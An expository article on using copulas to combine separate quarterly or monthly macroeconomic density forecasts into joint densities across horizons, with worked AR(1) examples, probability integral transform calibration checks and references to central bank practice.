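# Copulas for joint density forecasts across horizons in macroeconomics

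## What separate density forecasts leave out

A density forecast assigns probabilities to the whole range of values that a future quantity might take, while a point forecast gives a single number. For example, a central bank might expect GDP to grow by 0.4% next quarter, and also put a 10% chance on growth below −0.3% and a 10% chance on growth above 0.9%. Filling in every other percentile would give the bank a density forecast. Readers mostly see density forecasts as fan charts, which extend the line of past data with a central forecast and shade intervals of several probabilities around it. The intervals usually widen at longer horizons, which gives the chart its name. The Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank pioneered the chart in the 1990s. *Unknown measures* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, explains that a fan for inflation that widens only above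 its centre means a greater risk of inflation turning out higher than expected.

Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and wrote that its fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations" and should be dropped, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. That recommendation was among the main themes in the reactions Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised from economists who follow the Bank. The dispute is about what a central bank should publish, and staff who weigh the risks to next year's growth need the distributions either way.

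A fan chart shows a separate distribution for each future date, called the marginal predictive density for that date. It does not show how outcomes at different dates are related. Two forecasters could therefore publish identical charts and still disagree about which paths the economy is likely to follow. One might think that a bad first quarter usually leads to a bad second quarter, while the other thinks the two are unrelated. Their disagreement would appear only in a joint predictive density, which is a distribution for all the dates together. A copula turns a set of marginals into a joint density by adding the dependence between them.

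Adding a copula does not change the marginal distributions, so the quarterly fan chart stays the same. It changes only the forecasts of quantities that combine several horizons, such as growth over a calendar year or the chance that output falls for several quarters in a row. Someone who needs only a distribution for growth three quarters from now does not need a copula.

### Growth rates and the horizons they combine

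Quarter-on-quarter growth compares a quarter with the one before. Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and roughly equals the sum of the last four quarter-on-quarter rates. Annual-average growth compares the average level over a calendar year with the average over the previous one, and is usually what people mean when they say an economy grew by 1% "this year".

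Annual-average growth is also, approximately, a sum of quarterly rates, but with unequal weights. Take a forecaster at the end of a year, and write Yₜ for quarter-on-quarter growth in the fourth quarter just ended. Mogliani and Odendahl (2025), in *Density Forecast Transformations*, approximate annual-average growth in the coming year as

¼Yₜ₋₂ + ½Yₜ₋₁ + ¾Yₜ + Yₜ₊₁ + ¾Yₜ₊₂ + ½Yₜ₊₃ + ¼Yₜ₊₄

Growth in the first quarter of the new year gets full weight because it raises the level of output in all four quarters. Growth in the last quarter gets a weight of only 1/4 because it raises the level in that quarter alone. The first three terms belong to the old year, and they can matter a good deal. If output grows by 1% in each of the last three quarters of the old year and then stays flat throughout the new year, annual-average growth in the new year is still about 1.5%, while year-on-year growth in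 its final quarter is zero.

The other four terms are forecasts at four different horizons, and the four marginals alone do not determine the distribution of their weighted sum. The same problem is larger for inflation, because many forecasters produce monthly densities for the year-on-year rate. Annual-average inflation is close to the mean of twelve such rates, so a forecast made in December involves twelve horizons.

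### Direct and iterated forecasts

Whether the missing dependence is a problem at all depends on how the forecaster produced the marginals. An iterated forecast starts from a single equation for growth one quarter ahead,

yₜ₊₁ = α + βyₜ + eₜ₊₁

and runs it forward: the forecast for the first quarter goes into the right-hand side to produce the second, and so on. A forecaster who draws a random error e at every step gets a complete path from each run, and a bad draw in the first quarter carries over into the second through β. Many such runs make up a joint density with no further work. Vector autoregressions, which run several variables forward together, share this property.

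A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon h:

yₜ₊ₕ = αₕ + βₕyₜ + γₕxₜ + uₜ₊ₕ

Here x is a predictor, such as an index of financial stress. Everything on the right-hand side except the error is dated t, so the forecaster already knows it. To forecast growth two quarters ahead, the iterated equation with the same predictor would need the value of x one quarter ahead, and therefore a second model to forecast x.

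That is a modest burden with one predictor, but central banks now search through many. In *Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues assembled about 350 quarterly series, from bank lending to commodity prices, as possible signals of risk to euro-area growth and inflation. They narrowed these down to 135 and tested them at horizons of up to eight quarters. They used quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each chosen percentile of the outcome instead of one line for the average. Fitting several percentiles shows the broader shape of the distribution, as the Bank of England's *Beyond point estimates* explains for a model of UK GDP. Chahad and colleagues trace the method's popularity in this field to a 2019 paper on US growth by Adrian and co-authors, and describe it as current practice in central banks for assessing extreme outcomes.

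Direct forecasting is common in this kind of work but not universal. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), statistical models inform only the first two quarters of the Bank's three-year forecast, and a structural model of the whole economy anchors the rest. Such a model describes how the economy moves from one quarter to the next, so it can generate paths as an iterated forecast does.

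The direct method loses the link between horizons. The regression for one quarter ahead yields a distribution for uₜ₊₁ and the regression for two quarters ahead yields one for uₜ₊₂, but neither shows how the two errors move together. They usually do, since an energy shock in the first quarter will still affect output in the second. Often there is also no single equation to run forward instead. Chahad and colleagues, for example, shift the density from each of several regressions so that its peak matches the official staff projection, then combine the shifted densities into one. The result is only a separate distribution for each quarter.

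### The request that prompted the method

This became a practical problem for an expert group of the Eurosystem (the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area). The group had built tools for predicting risks to GDP growth and inflation with direct quantile regressions. Mogliani and Odendahl (2024) report in *Density Forecast Transformations*, a set of workshop slides with the same title as their later paper, that the group then faced a "new requirement" to produce annual-average densities as well as quarterly ones, and to make the two consistent. The requirement arose because the official projections mainly concern calendar years, especially at longer horizons, as Chahad and colleagues note.

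The group could have run a second regression with annual-average growth as its target, but the mean of the resulting annual density might not agree with the quarterly means. A bank that publishes both could then give inconsistent forecasts for the same year. The group could also have drawn a growth rate at random from each quarterly density, separately, and averaged the draws with the usual formula. The means would then agree, but this method assumes that forecast errors at different horizons are unrelated, which Chahad and colleagues say the data usually contradict.

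Matteo Mogliani of the Banque de France and Florens Odendahl of the Banco de España, both members of the group, proposed solving this problem with a copula. Their method takes the quarterly densities as given, whatever model or judgement produced them, estimates the dependence between horizons from the densities' past record, and uses it to join them. It suits institutions that cannot easily change their forecasting process and anyone working from survey densities that come at only one frequency. The idea first circulated under the title "Density forecast frequency transformation via copulas", according to the abstract of *Density forecast transformations* (2024), and is now part of the group's software.

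Patton introduced conditional copulas to economics in 2006, mostly to describe dependence between variables at the same date. Smith and Vahey (2016) built a copula model of several US macroeconomic series that also covered dependence over time. Smith and Vahey's copula is part of the forecasting model, whereas Mogliani and Odendahl apply a copula to existing forecasts.

### The probability integral transform

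To find out how errors at different horizons move together, a forecaster has to compare errors that may come from very different distributions. A miss of half a percentage point is a large error when the density was narrow and a small one when it was wide. The probability integral transform, or PIT, puts all of them on the same scale. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that actually occurred:

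PIT = G(y)

where G is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast for one origin and one horizon, and y is the outcome.

Suppose the density forecast for next quarter's growth is normal with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and growth turns out to be 0.2%. The forecast put a probability of 0.27 on growth of 0.2% or less, so the PIT is 0.27. Suppose the density made at the same time for the following quarter is also normal, with a mean of 0.4% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and output falls by 0.2%. The PIT for that horizon is 0.16. Both PITs are below 0.5, so growth was below the forecast median at both horizons. One such pair could be chance, but if low PITs at one horizon tend to occur with low PITs at the next across many forecast origins, the errors are positively dependent.

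When a forecast is right, its PITs follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The outcome should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 30th percentile 30% of the time, and so on. This holds for any continuous distribution, skewed or not, so forecasters also use PITs to check whether their densities are reliable.

Applying the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, to a PIT gives a normal score. In the example the scores are −0.6 and −1.0, meaning that the outcomes fell 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations below their forecast means. With a skewed density, the score no longer measures standard deviations from the mean, but it still shows how far into the tail the outcome fell.

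### Sklar's theorem and the Gaussian copula

The result that allows a forecaster to treat marginals and dependence separately is Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959. It holds that any joint distribution splits into its marginal distributions and a copula, where a copula is itself a joint distribution whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. For growth in the next four quarters, with joint cumulative distribution function Q and marginal functions G₁ to G₄,

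Q(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) = C(G₁(y₁), G₂(y₂), G₃(y₃), G₄(y₄))

The converse of the theorem also holds, and it is the part a forecaster needs. Substituting any four marginals and any copula C into the right-hand side gives a valid joint distribution with those marginals.

The marginals are the same whichever copula is used. As y₂, y₃ and y₄ grow without limit, G₂, G₃ and G₄ approach 1. The left-hand side then becomes the probability that first-quarter growth is at most y₁, and the right-hand side becomes C(G₁(y₁), 1, 1, 1), which equals G₁(y₁) because the copula's own marginals are uniform. The same argument works for the other quarters. So the choice of copula cannot change the quarterly fan chart or correct a quarterly density that was wrong.

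Mogliani and Odendahl use the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution:

C(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u₁), Φ⁻¹(u₂), Φ⁻¹(u₃), Φ⁻¹(u₄))

Each u is a cumulative probability from one of the marginals. Φ⁻¹ turns it into a normal score, and Φ_R is the joint distribution function of standard normal variables with correlation matrix R. Only the dependence is Gaussian, so the marginals can still be skewed or fat-tailed. R contains one correlation for each pair of horizons, or 6 for four quarters and 66 for twelve months. The forecaster estimates these correlations from past PITs.

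If R is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the product u₁u₂u₃u₄, which is the independence benchmark. Using it gives the same result as drawing each quarter separately from its own density. A forecaster who skips the copula step and averages separate draws is therefore still using a copula, one in which every correlation is zero. Mogliani and Odendahl call this forecaster "dependence-inattentive."

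The copula's effect depends on the quantity being forecast. The mean of annual-average growth is the same under any copula, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. But the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms, so positive correlation between quarters makes the annual distribution wider than independence implies. Positive correlation narrows the distribution of a difference between two quarters, such as how much faster growth will be in the fourth quarter than in the first. The copula does not affect year-on-year growth one quarter ahead, which combines a single forecast with three figures that are already published. The joint density also gives the distribution for a later quarter conditional on particular outcomes in the earlier ones, which the marginal densities alone cannot provide.

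The probability of an event that spans several quarters can change a great deal with the dependence between them. Suppose the forecast median is zero growth in each of the next four quarters, so that output has an even chance of falling in any one of them. Under the independence benchmark, the probability that it falls in all four is one half to the fourth power, or about 6%. Suppose instead that every pair of quarters has a correlation of 0.5 in R. Four normal scores with that correlation can be produced by making five independent standard normal draws, subtracting the fifth from each of the first four, and dividing by the square root of two. Output falls in all four quarters when all four scores are negative, which happens exactly when the fifth draw is the largest of the five. The probability is therefore one in five, or 20%, more than three times the probability under independence, although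 the quarterly fan chart is the same in both cases.

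## What assuming independence costs, worked through for a simple process

The 20% chance of four falling quarters in a row rests on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between quarters. How large such correlations are in practice, and how much harm a forecaster does by ignoring them, depends on how persistent the series is. In *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl work this out for a first-order autoregression, the simplest model in which growth has some momentum. Every distribution in it is normal, so the correct density for a sum of quarters has an exact formula, and so does the density that the independence benchmark produces. The model is

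Yₜ₊₁ = ρYₜ + εₜ₊₁

where Y is growth measured from its long-run mean, ρ is a number between −1 and 1, and the shocks ε are independent normal draws with variance σ². With ρ = 0.5, half of any deviation from the mean survives into the next quarter.

### Forecast errors at different horizons share shocks

The best forecast for h quarters ahead is ρʰYₜ. A direct forecast and an iterated one both arrive at it if they have the right coefficients, and they then make the same errors. Write ε₁ for the shock in the first quarter after the forecast origin, ε₂ for the shock in the second, and so on. The errors at the first four horizons are

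e₁ = ε₁

e₂ = ρε₁ + ε₂

e₃ = ρ²ε₁ + ρε₂ + ε₃

e₄ = ρ³ε₁ + ρ²ε₂ + ρε₃ + ε₄

Nobody could have forecast ε₁, and it enters all four errors. If ρ is positive, ε₁ pushes all four in the same direction, by a smaller amount each quarter.

Each error is also ρ times the previous one plus a new shock, eₕ = ρeₕ₋₁ + εₕ. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, prove a more general version for series that depend on several of their own past values, possibly through a nonlinear function that changes over time. The error at horizon h is then a new shock plus a weighted sum of the errors at earlier horizons from the same origin, plus a remainder that is zero when the function is linear. The result assumes optimal forecasts and treats the future values of outside predictors as known. Real GDP forecasts meet neither condition, but that is no reason to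 expect less dependence, since a predictor that moves unexpectedly in the first quarter will usually affect growth in several quarters.

The variances and correlations follow from the list of errors. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up, and the error variance at horizon h is

Vₕ = σ²(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²ʰ⁻²) = σ²(1 − ρ²ʰ)/(1 − ρ²)

For two horizons j and h, with j the shorter, eₕ equals ρʰ⁻ʲeⱼ plus shocks that arrive after quarter j and have nothing to do with eⱼ. The covariance is therefore ρʰ⁻ʲVⱼ. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

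Corr(eⱼ, eₕ) = ρʰ⁻ʲ √(Vⱼ/Vₕ)

The variance grows with the horizon, so the square root is below 1. The correlation between adjacent errors is therefore somewhat lower than ρ at short horizons and close to ρ further out. Jordà and Marcellino (2007), in *Path Forecast Evaluation*, illustrate this rise with ρ = 0.75, where the correlation is 0.60 between the first two horizons and 0.68 between the second and third. They add that a positive moving-average term, through which a shock directly affects the next period, raises the correlation further, and that such terms are statistically significant for several macroeconomic series, including US inflation.

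In the same example, bands that are correct at each horizon are an unreliable guide to which pairs of outcomes are likely. Suppose growth comes in 1.9 standard deviations above forecast in the first quarter and 1.9 below in the second. Both outcomes lie inside the usual two-standard-error bands, but the pair lies far outside the ellipse that contains 95% of pairs. If growth instead comes in 2.1 standard deviations above forecast in both quarters, both outcomes lie outside the bands, but the pair lies inside the ellipse.

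One shortcut is to set each correlation to ρ raised to the distance between the horizons. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for large pretrained forecasting models that output a separate distribution for each horizon, estimating ρ from the autocorrelation of each series. The shortcut gives the correlation between two values of the series rather than between two forecast errors from the same origin, but with ρ = 0.5 it would overstate the variance of a four-quarter sum by only about 3%.

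### Four quarters with ρ = 0.5

Take ρ = 0.5 and a shock variance of 1. The error variances and correlations at the four horizons are:

| Horizon | Variance | Correlation with horizon 1 | with horizon 2 | with horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | | |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.45 | | |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 0.49 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Year-on-year growth four quarters ahead is roughly the sum of the four quarterly rates. The independence benchmark adds the four variances and gets 4.89. The correct variance also includes twice the sum of the six covariances, which comes to 4.94, for a total of 9.83. Collecting the terms by shock gives the same answer. The error in the sum is 1.875ε₁ + 1.75ε₂ + 1.5ε₃ + ε₄, and the squares of those four numbers add up to 9.83. For any ρ and any number of horizons h, the variance of the sum is

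σ² × the sum over j = 1 to h of [(1 − ρʲ)/(1 − ρ)]²

The benchmark therefore understates the variance by half and the standard deviation by about 30% (2.21 instead of 3.13). Its 90% interval contains the outcome only 75% of the time. The error is proportionally larger farther into the tails. Growth falls below the benchmark's 5th percentile about one time in eight, and below its 1st percentile one time in twenty. None of these probabilities depends on the size of the shocks, since σ² scales both variances equally.

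Both forecasters have the same mean for the sum, because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on the copula. If growth is 2 points above its long-run mean at the origin, the four forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points above it, so both forecasters expect the sum to be 1.875 points above its own long-run mean. *12.5 Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a page in an OTexts forecasting textbook, has an example with Australian gas production. Six monthly point forecasts add up to 281.8, and the mean of 10,000 simulated six-month totals is 281.7. The page recommends simulation for the interval because the errors are correlated.

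For annual-average growth in the coming calendar year, the future quarters have weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The old year's quarters are already known and add no variance. The benchmark's variance is 2.11 and the correct one is 3.93, so the benchmark's 90% interval covers about 77% of outcomes. The shortfall is slightly smaller than for the plain sum because the later, more correlated quarters get less weight. This no longer helps in the second calendar year, whose average growth combines seven future quarters with weights that rise from 1/4 to 1 and fall back to 1/4. The variances are then 3.65 and 8.77, and coverage drops to 71%.

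These figures are for one process, and other joint distributions fit the same quarterly densities. Given the four quarterly variances in the table, the variance of the sum could be anything from zero, if the errors cancel exactly, to 19.5, if they are perfectly positively correlated. Independence gives one value in that range, and without evidence about past errors a forecaster has no particular reason to assume it.

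### How the gain grows with persistence and horizon

Coverage shows that the benchmark's density is too narrow, but not how much worse it is overall. For that, Mogliani and Odendahl use scores such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a loss for a whole predictive distribution. In expectation form, as Baron and colleagues write it, the CRPS is the average distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For two normal densities with the same mean, this leads to a short formula. Let r be the benchmark's standard deviation divided by the correct one. The benchmark's expected CRPS is then

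√(2(1 + r²)) − r

times the expected CRPS of the correct forecast. At r = 1 the expression equals 1, and it rises slowly on either side. In the four-quarter example r is 0.71, and using the correct density lowers the CRPS by only 2.5%, even though the benchmark has half the right variance.

The next table gives the same calculation for plain sums over 4 and 12 horizons. The last column uses the quantile score at 10%, which evaluates only the forecast's 10th percentile. Gains are reductions relative to the benchmark's score.

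| ρ | Horizons summed | Correct variance ÷ benchmark variance | Coverage of benchmark's 90% interval | CRPS gain | 10% quantile score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.34 | 84% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.45 | 83% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.77 | 78% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 2.15 | 74% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.25 | 73% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 3.35 | 63% | 6.1% | 17.5% |
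| 0.8 | 4 | 2.70 | 68% | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 5.56 | 51% | 10.1% | 26.6% |

A forecaster who has densities for month-on-month growth and wants one for year-on-year growth a year ahead must combine twelve horizons. For that case with ρ = 0.6, *Density forecast transformations* reports a gain of about 7% in the CRPS and 15 to 18% in the two tail scores, the quantile-weighted CRPS and the 10% quantile score. The exact formulas give 6.1%, 14.5% and 17.5%, so the published CRPS figure looks slightly high and the tail figures are about right.

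The gains are larger in the tails because the two densities differ only in their spread. The two forecasts have the same median, so they earn the same score there, and they move further apart as the percentile moves away from it. The ordinary CRPS averages over all percentiles, including the many near the centre where the forecasts differ little. A central bank that wants the probability of a bad year should therefore put more weight on the last column of the table than on the one before it.

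When ρ is low, adding horizons does less to increase the gain from modeling dependence. As the number of horizons grows, the ratio of the two variances approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 1.5 for ρ = 0.2 and 9 for ρ = 0.8. With ρ = 0.2, most of the loss from assuming independence is already present at four horizons, and it is small. These gains all assume that the forecaster knows ρ exactly. Estimation error could easily wipe out a gain of half a percent for a forecaster who has to estimate the correlations from a few dozen past forecasts.

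### When ρ is negative

A negative ρ means that a rise tends to reverse in the next period, as when warm weather leads people to spend a month earlier. Adjacent errors are then negatively correlated and partly cancel in a sum. The variances at the individual horizons depend only on ρ², so they are the same for ρ = −0.5 as for ρ = 0.5. If growth is at its long-run mean at the forecast origin, the two processes have identical fan charts.

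The independence benchmark gives the four-quarter sum a variance of 4.89 for both processes, but the correct variance is 9.83 for ρ = 0.5 and 2.20 for ρ = −0.5. For ρ = −0.5, the benchmark is therefore too wide. Its 90% interval covers nearly 99% of outcomes, and growth falls below its 10th percentile only about 3% of the time, so a forecaster who relied on it would exaggerate the risk of a bad year. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, describe the same contrast for a portfolio over five days, where losses cluster if daily returns are positively correlated and cancel if they are negatively correlated.

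Accounting for the dependence still improves the forecast when ρ is negative. With ρ = −0.5 and four quarters, the correct density improves on the benchmark's CRPS by 4.6%, compared with 2.5% for ρ = 0.5. Mogliani and Odendahl also find gains for negative ρ, especially at long horizons, but report that the steady rise in gains with persistence and horizon partly breaks down when ρ is strongly negative and the horizon is short. One possible reason is that the correct variance grows unevenly. With ρ close to −1, a shock's effect on growth changes sign each period and shrinks only slowly. The correct variance therefore barely rises when a sum goes from one horizon to two or from three to four, but rises much more when it goes from two to three or from four to five. For ρ = −0.9 and a shock variance of 1, it is 1.00, 1.01, 1.84, 1.87 and 2.57 for sums of one to five horizons. The benchmark's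 variance rises substantially at every step, so its ratio to the correct variance climbs unevenly, from 2.8 for two horizons to 2.9 for three, 4.4 for four and 4.6 for five.

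## Preparing the marginal forecasts and their past record

With real data the forecaster does not know ρ and must estimate the copula correlations from past PITs. The PITs go in a table with one row per forecast origin and one column per horizon. Each entry requires a full forecast distribution for that origin and horizon.

### From predicted percentiles to a distribution

Quantile regression predicts a set of percentiles, not a full distribution. Fitting the line for the 10th percentile penalises an outcome below the line nine times as much as one the same distance above it, so about 10% of past outcomes lie below the fitted line. A PIT requires the cumulative probability at any value, including values between the predicted percentiles, below the lowest or above the highest.

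One way to turn a few predicted percentiles into a full density is to fit a smooth curve to them. In the simulations of *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl predict the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles and fit a skew-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with one parameter each for its centre, spread, asymmetry and tail thickness. The fitted curve has a single peak, and its shape below the 5th and above the 95th percentile comes from the skew-t formula rather than from data.

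For US inflation, the same paper predicts all 99 percentiles from the 1st to the 99th and joins them with straight lines. Write qᵢ for the predicted i-th percentile. If the outcome y lies between qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁, its PIT is

G(y) = i/100 + (1/100) × (y − qᵢ)/(qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ)

Suppose the 30th percentile is 2.00% inflation and the 31st is 2.04%. An outcome of 2.01% lies a quarter of the way between them, so its PIT is 0.3025. This interpolation imposes no particular shape on the density.

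Each percentile has its own regression, so the predicted 31st percentile can fall below the 30th. The cumulative probability would then fall as inflation rises, which is impossible, so Mogliani and Odendahl sort the 99 predictions into ascending order. The skew-t does not need sorting because its cumulative probability always rises. Sorting does not make the extreme percentiles more reliable. The inflation regressions use 180 monthly observations (15 years), so only one or two outcomes lie below the line for the 1st percentile.

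### PITs of exactly 0 or 1

Mogliani and Odendahl extend the last straight segment of the cumulative distribution at the same slope beyond the outermost percentiles. In the lower tail, the cumulative probability therefore falls from 0.01 at the 1st percentile, q₁, to zero over a distance of q₂ − q₁, where q₂ is the 2nd percentile. If the 1st percentile is −1.0% and the 2nd is −0.8%, the forecast assigns no probability to anything below −1.2%. The formula gives −0.015 for an outcome of −1.5%, so the forecaster has to record a PIT of 0 instead.

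Even a good forecast will produce some PITs of exactly 0 or 1. If the true distribution is normal and all 99 percentiles are correct, the extended lines reach 0 and 1 about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so about 0.9% of outcomes fall outside the covered range. The first training sample for inflation has 1,452 PITs (121 origins times 12 horizons), and about 14 of them would be exactly 0 or 1.

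A PIT of 0 has a normal score of minus infinity, and one infinite score leaves the correlation between two columns of scores undefined. A rank correlation uses only the order of the PITs, so zeros affect it little. At worst, zeros create ties, because two outcomes below the covered range both get a PIT of 0 even if one was much further out.

A forecaster who works with normal scores can cap the PITs at 0.005 and 0.995, close to the probability that the straight-line tail leaves out. A cap much nearer to 0 is risky because a PIT of 0.0001 has a score of −3.7, and a few of those can dominate an estimate from a hundred rows. Another option is to replace each PIT with its rank in the column divided by one more than the number of rows, which always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Counting the 0s and 1s first is worthwhile with either method, because many more than expected would mean that the tails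 are too thin, and capping hides this.

### The table of PITs

The PITs of a regression estimated on the whole sample would make it look more accurate than it was, because the estimation uses the outcomes being predicted. In a pseudo out-of-sample exercise, the forecaster re-estimates the model at each past origin, using only data up to that date, and forecasts every horizon. For US inflation, Mogliani and Odendahl start in December 1974 with data going back to January 1960 and repeat the exercise every month until December 2021. If the institution also adjusts its densities, for example by tilting them towards an official projection, it should adjust the past densities in the same way.

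The next table is an invented example for quarterly growth. The forecaster has data through the first quarter of 2026.

| Forecast origin | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q4 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 2025 Q1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.66 | |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.52 | 0.70 | | |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.74 | | | |

The blank cells are for forecasts whose outcomes are still in the future. Mogliani and Odendahl use only complete rows, so here the training sample would end with the first quarter of 2025. Cells on the same diagonal refer to the same outcome. For example, growth in the first quarter of 2026 was above the median of all four forecasts for that quarter, with PITs of 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61.

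The exercise is only "pseudo" out-of-sample because statistical agencies revise their figures. A forecaster in 1995 did not have today's estimate of growth in 1994, and Mogliani and Odendahl do not use real-time data. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) measure outcomes with first estimates in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, a study of survey densities. For growth between the second quarters of 1981 and 1982, they take both levels of GDP from the data as they stood in the third quarter of 1982. They also allow for publication delays by adding an outcome to the record only once a forecaster could have known it.

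Past forecasts reconstructed from revised data can reflect information that forecasters did not have at the time. Revised data may also hide some of the dependence between forecast errors at different horizons. If the first estimate of current growth is too high, a forecaster who relies on it carries the mistake into the forecasts for every horizon. The errors then share a source that is missing when the forecasts are reconstructed from revised data.

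### Checking each column

The simplest check that a column of PITs is uniform is a histogram with five bars, each of which should hold about 20% of the values. Wu and Griffin (2026) explain in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that a hump in the middle means the densities are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a tilt means they are biased. Averaging the densities of several models tends to produce a hump even if each model is well calibrated, because differences between the models' means add to the variance of the averaged density.

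In *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation* (2014), Rossi and Sekhposyan put a band around the 20% of PITs expected in each histogram bar, with a half-width of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/P) for P PITs. With 121 PITs, the band extends 7 percentage points either side of 20%. Mogliani and Odendahl have only 32 PITs per horizon for US GDP growth when they make their first annual forecast, which widens the band to 14 points either side, so a bar holding anywhere from 6% to 34% of the PITs would pass.

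Each of these bands applies to one bar at a time, so a correct forecast will have at least one bar outside its band roughly one time in five. Simultaneous bands control the chance of any false alarm across the whole chart. *Simultaneous inference bands for the PIT histogram*, a 2026 Bundesbank discussion paper by Demetrescu, Kießner and Knüppel, covers these bands, and *Graphical test for discrete uniformity and its applications* (2022) gives methods for computing them for the cumulative distribution of the PITs. A cruder approach is to use a 99% band for each of the five bars, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below about 5%. With 121 PITs, this widens the band from 7 points to 9.

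The formula for the band also assumes that the PITs in a column are independent, which is generally false beyond one period ahead. Four-quarter-ahead forecasts from neighbouring origins share three quarters of shocks. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) therefore requires only that each PIT at horizon h be uniform whatever the PITs from at least h periods earlier were, and allows dependence between closer ones. Keeping only every h-th row could restore independence, but at the four-quarter horizon it would leave 8 of 32 rows.

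Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, keep all the rows and adjust the critical values. For every number r between 0 and 1, they compare r with the share of PITs at or below r, and one version of the test uses the largest gap. With independent PITs, it rejects at the 5% level when that gap exceeds about 1.36/√P, which is 12 percentage points for P = 121 PITs and 24 points for P = 32. In the smaller sample, nearly three quarters of outcomes could fall below the forecast median without the gap there causing a rejection. For longer horizons, the critical values come from simulations that use the estimated serial correlation of the PITs. This version rejects correct forecasts slightly too often in small samples.

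Rossi and Sekhposyan's test evaluates densities as the forecaster issued them, including the noise in the estimated parameters. Older tests evaluate whether the model is correct at its true parameter values. Suppose growth is normal with a mean of 1, and the forecaster fits a normal model but estimates the mean from only two observations. The older null hypothesis is true, but Rossi and Sekhposyan's is false because an average of two observations is a poor estimate of the mean. Their test is the relevant one for a copula, since the copula will join the noisy densities. Mogliani and Odendahl apply the same test to their simulated annual densities.

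A forecaster who ignores current information and issues the long-run distribution of growth every quarter can have uniform PITs, so a forecast can pass the test without being good.

### Constant distortions and shifts over time

If the densities at some horizon are too narrow to the same degree at every origin, each PIT is more extreme than it should be, but the order of the PITs in the column doesn't change. More generally, any constant distortion that turns higher correct PITs into higher observed ones doesn't change the ranks or the rank correlations with other columns. The forecaster can therefore estimate R correctly from densities that are badly calibrated in this way.

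The distortion still carries over to the joint density because the copula leaves the marginals unchanged. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, the correct standard deviation of the four-quarter sum is 3.13. If every quarterly density is 20% too narrow, the standard deviation falls to 2.50 even with the correct copula, and the 90% interval covers only 81% of outcomes. Ignoring dependence as well would reduce the standard deviation to 1.77 and the coverage to 65%.

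A constant distortion is fairly easy to correct when the record is long enough. If 12% of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 5th percentile, the forecaster can relabel the 5th percentile of future forecasts as the 12th and adjust the other percentiles in the same way. Wu and Griffin show that the best possible correction of this kind is the cumulative distribution of the PITs, but that a poorly estimated correction can leave the forecast worse than before, which is a real danger with 32 PITs.

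Miscalibration that changes over time is a bigger problem for the copula, because it can create correlation between columns. Suppose the errors at two horizons are unrelated, but the forecasts at both were one standard deviation too high in the first half of the sample and one standard deviation too low in the second. The normal scores then average −1 in the first half and +1 in the second. Their correlation is 0.5 over the whole sample, although it is zero within each half. A shift half as large would produce a correlation of 0.2.

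Whether that correlation belongs in R depends on what caused the shift. If the forecasts could become biased again without warning, it belongs there, because a bias common to all horizons makes the errors move together and next year's growth more uncertain. If the forecaster has since corrected the fault that caused the bias, including the correlation will make R exaggerate the dependence, and the annual density will be too wide.

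In the example, the histogram for the whole sample would be U-shaped, which misleadingly suggests that the densities are too narrow, while separate histograms for the two halves would tilt in opposite directions. Plotting the PITs in date order is therefore a useful check. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional predictive density evaluation in the presence of instabilities*, developed tests that can detect a fault present in only part of the sample. In a 2014 study of US macroeconomic forecasts, they tested whether the average PIT and the average squared PIT changed over time, and found some instability, especially one year ahead and more for output growth than for inflation.

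Wu and Griffin's method updates its correction to the forecasts after each new outcome. For nine exchange rates and US inflation, it generally made the probability integral transforms (PITs) more uniform, and it improved accuracy most where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. But for a direct forecast four quarters ahead, each PIT can be computed only a year after the forecast, so the correction would respond late to a shift.

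### Survey densities for calendar years

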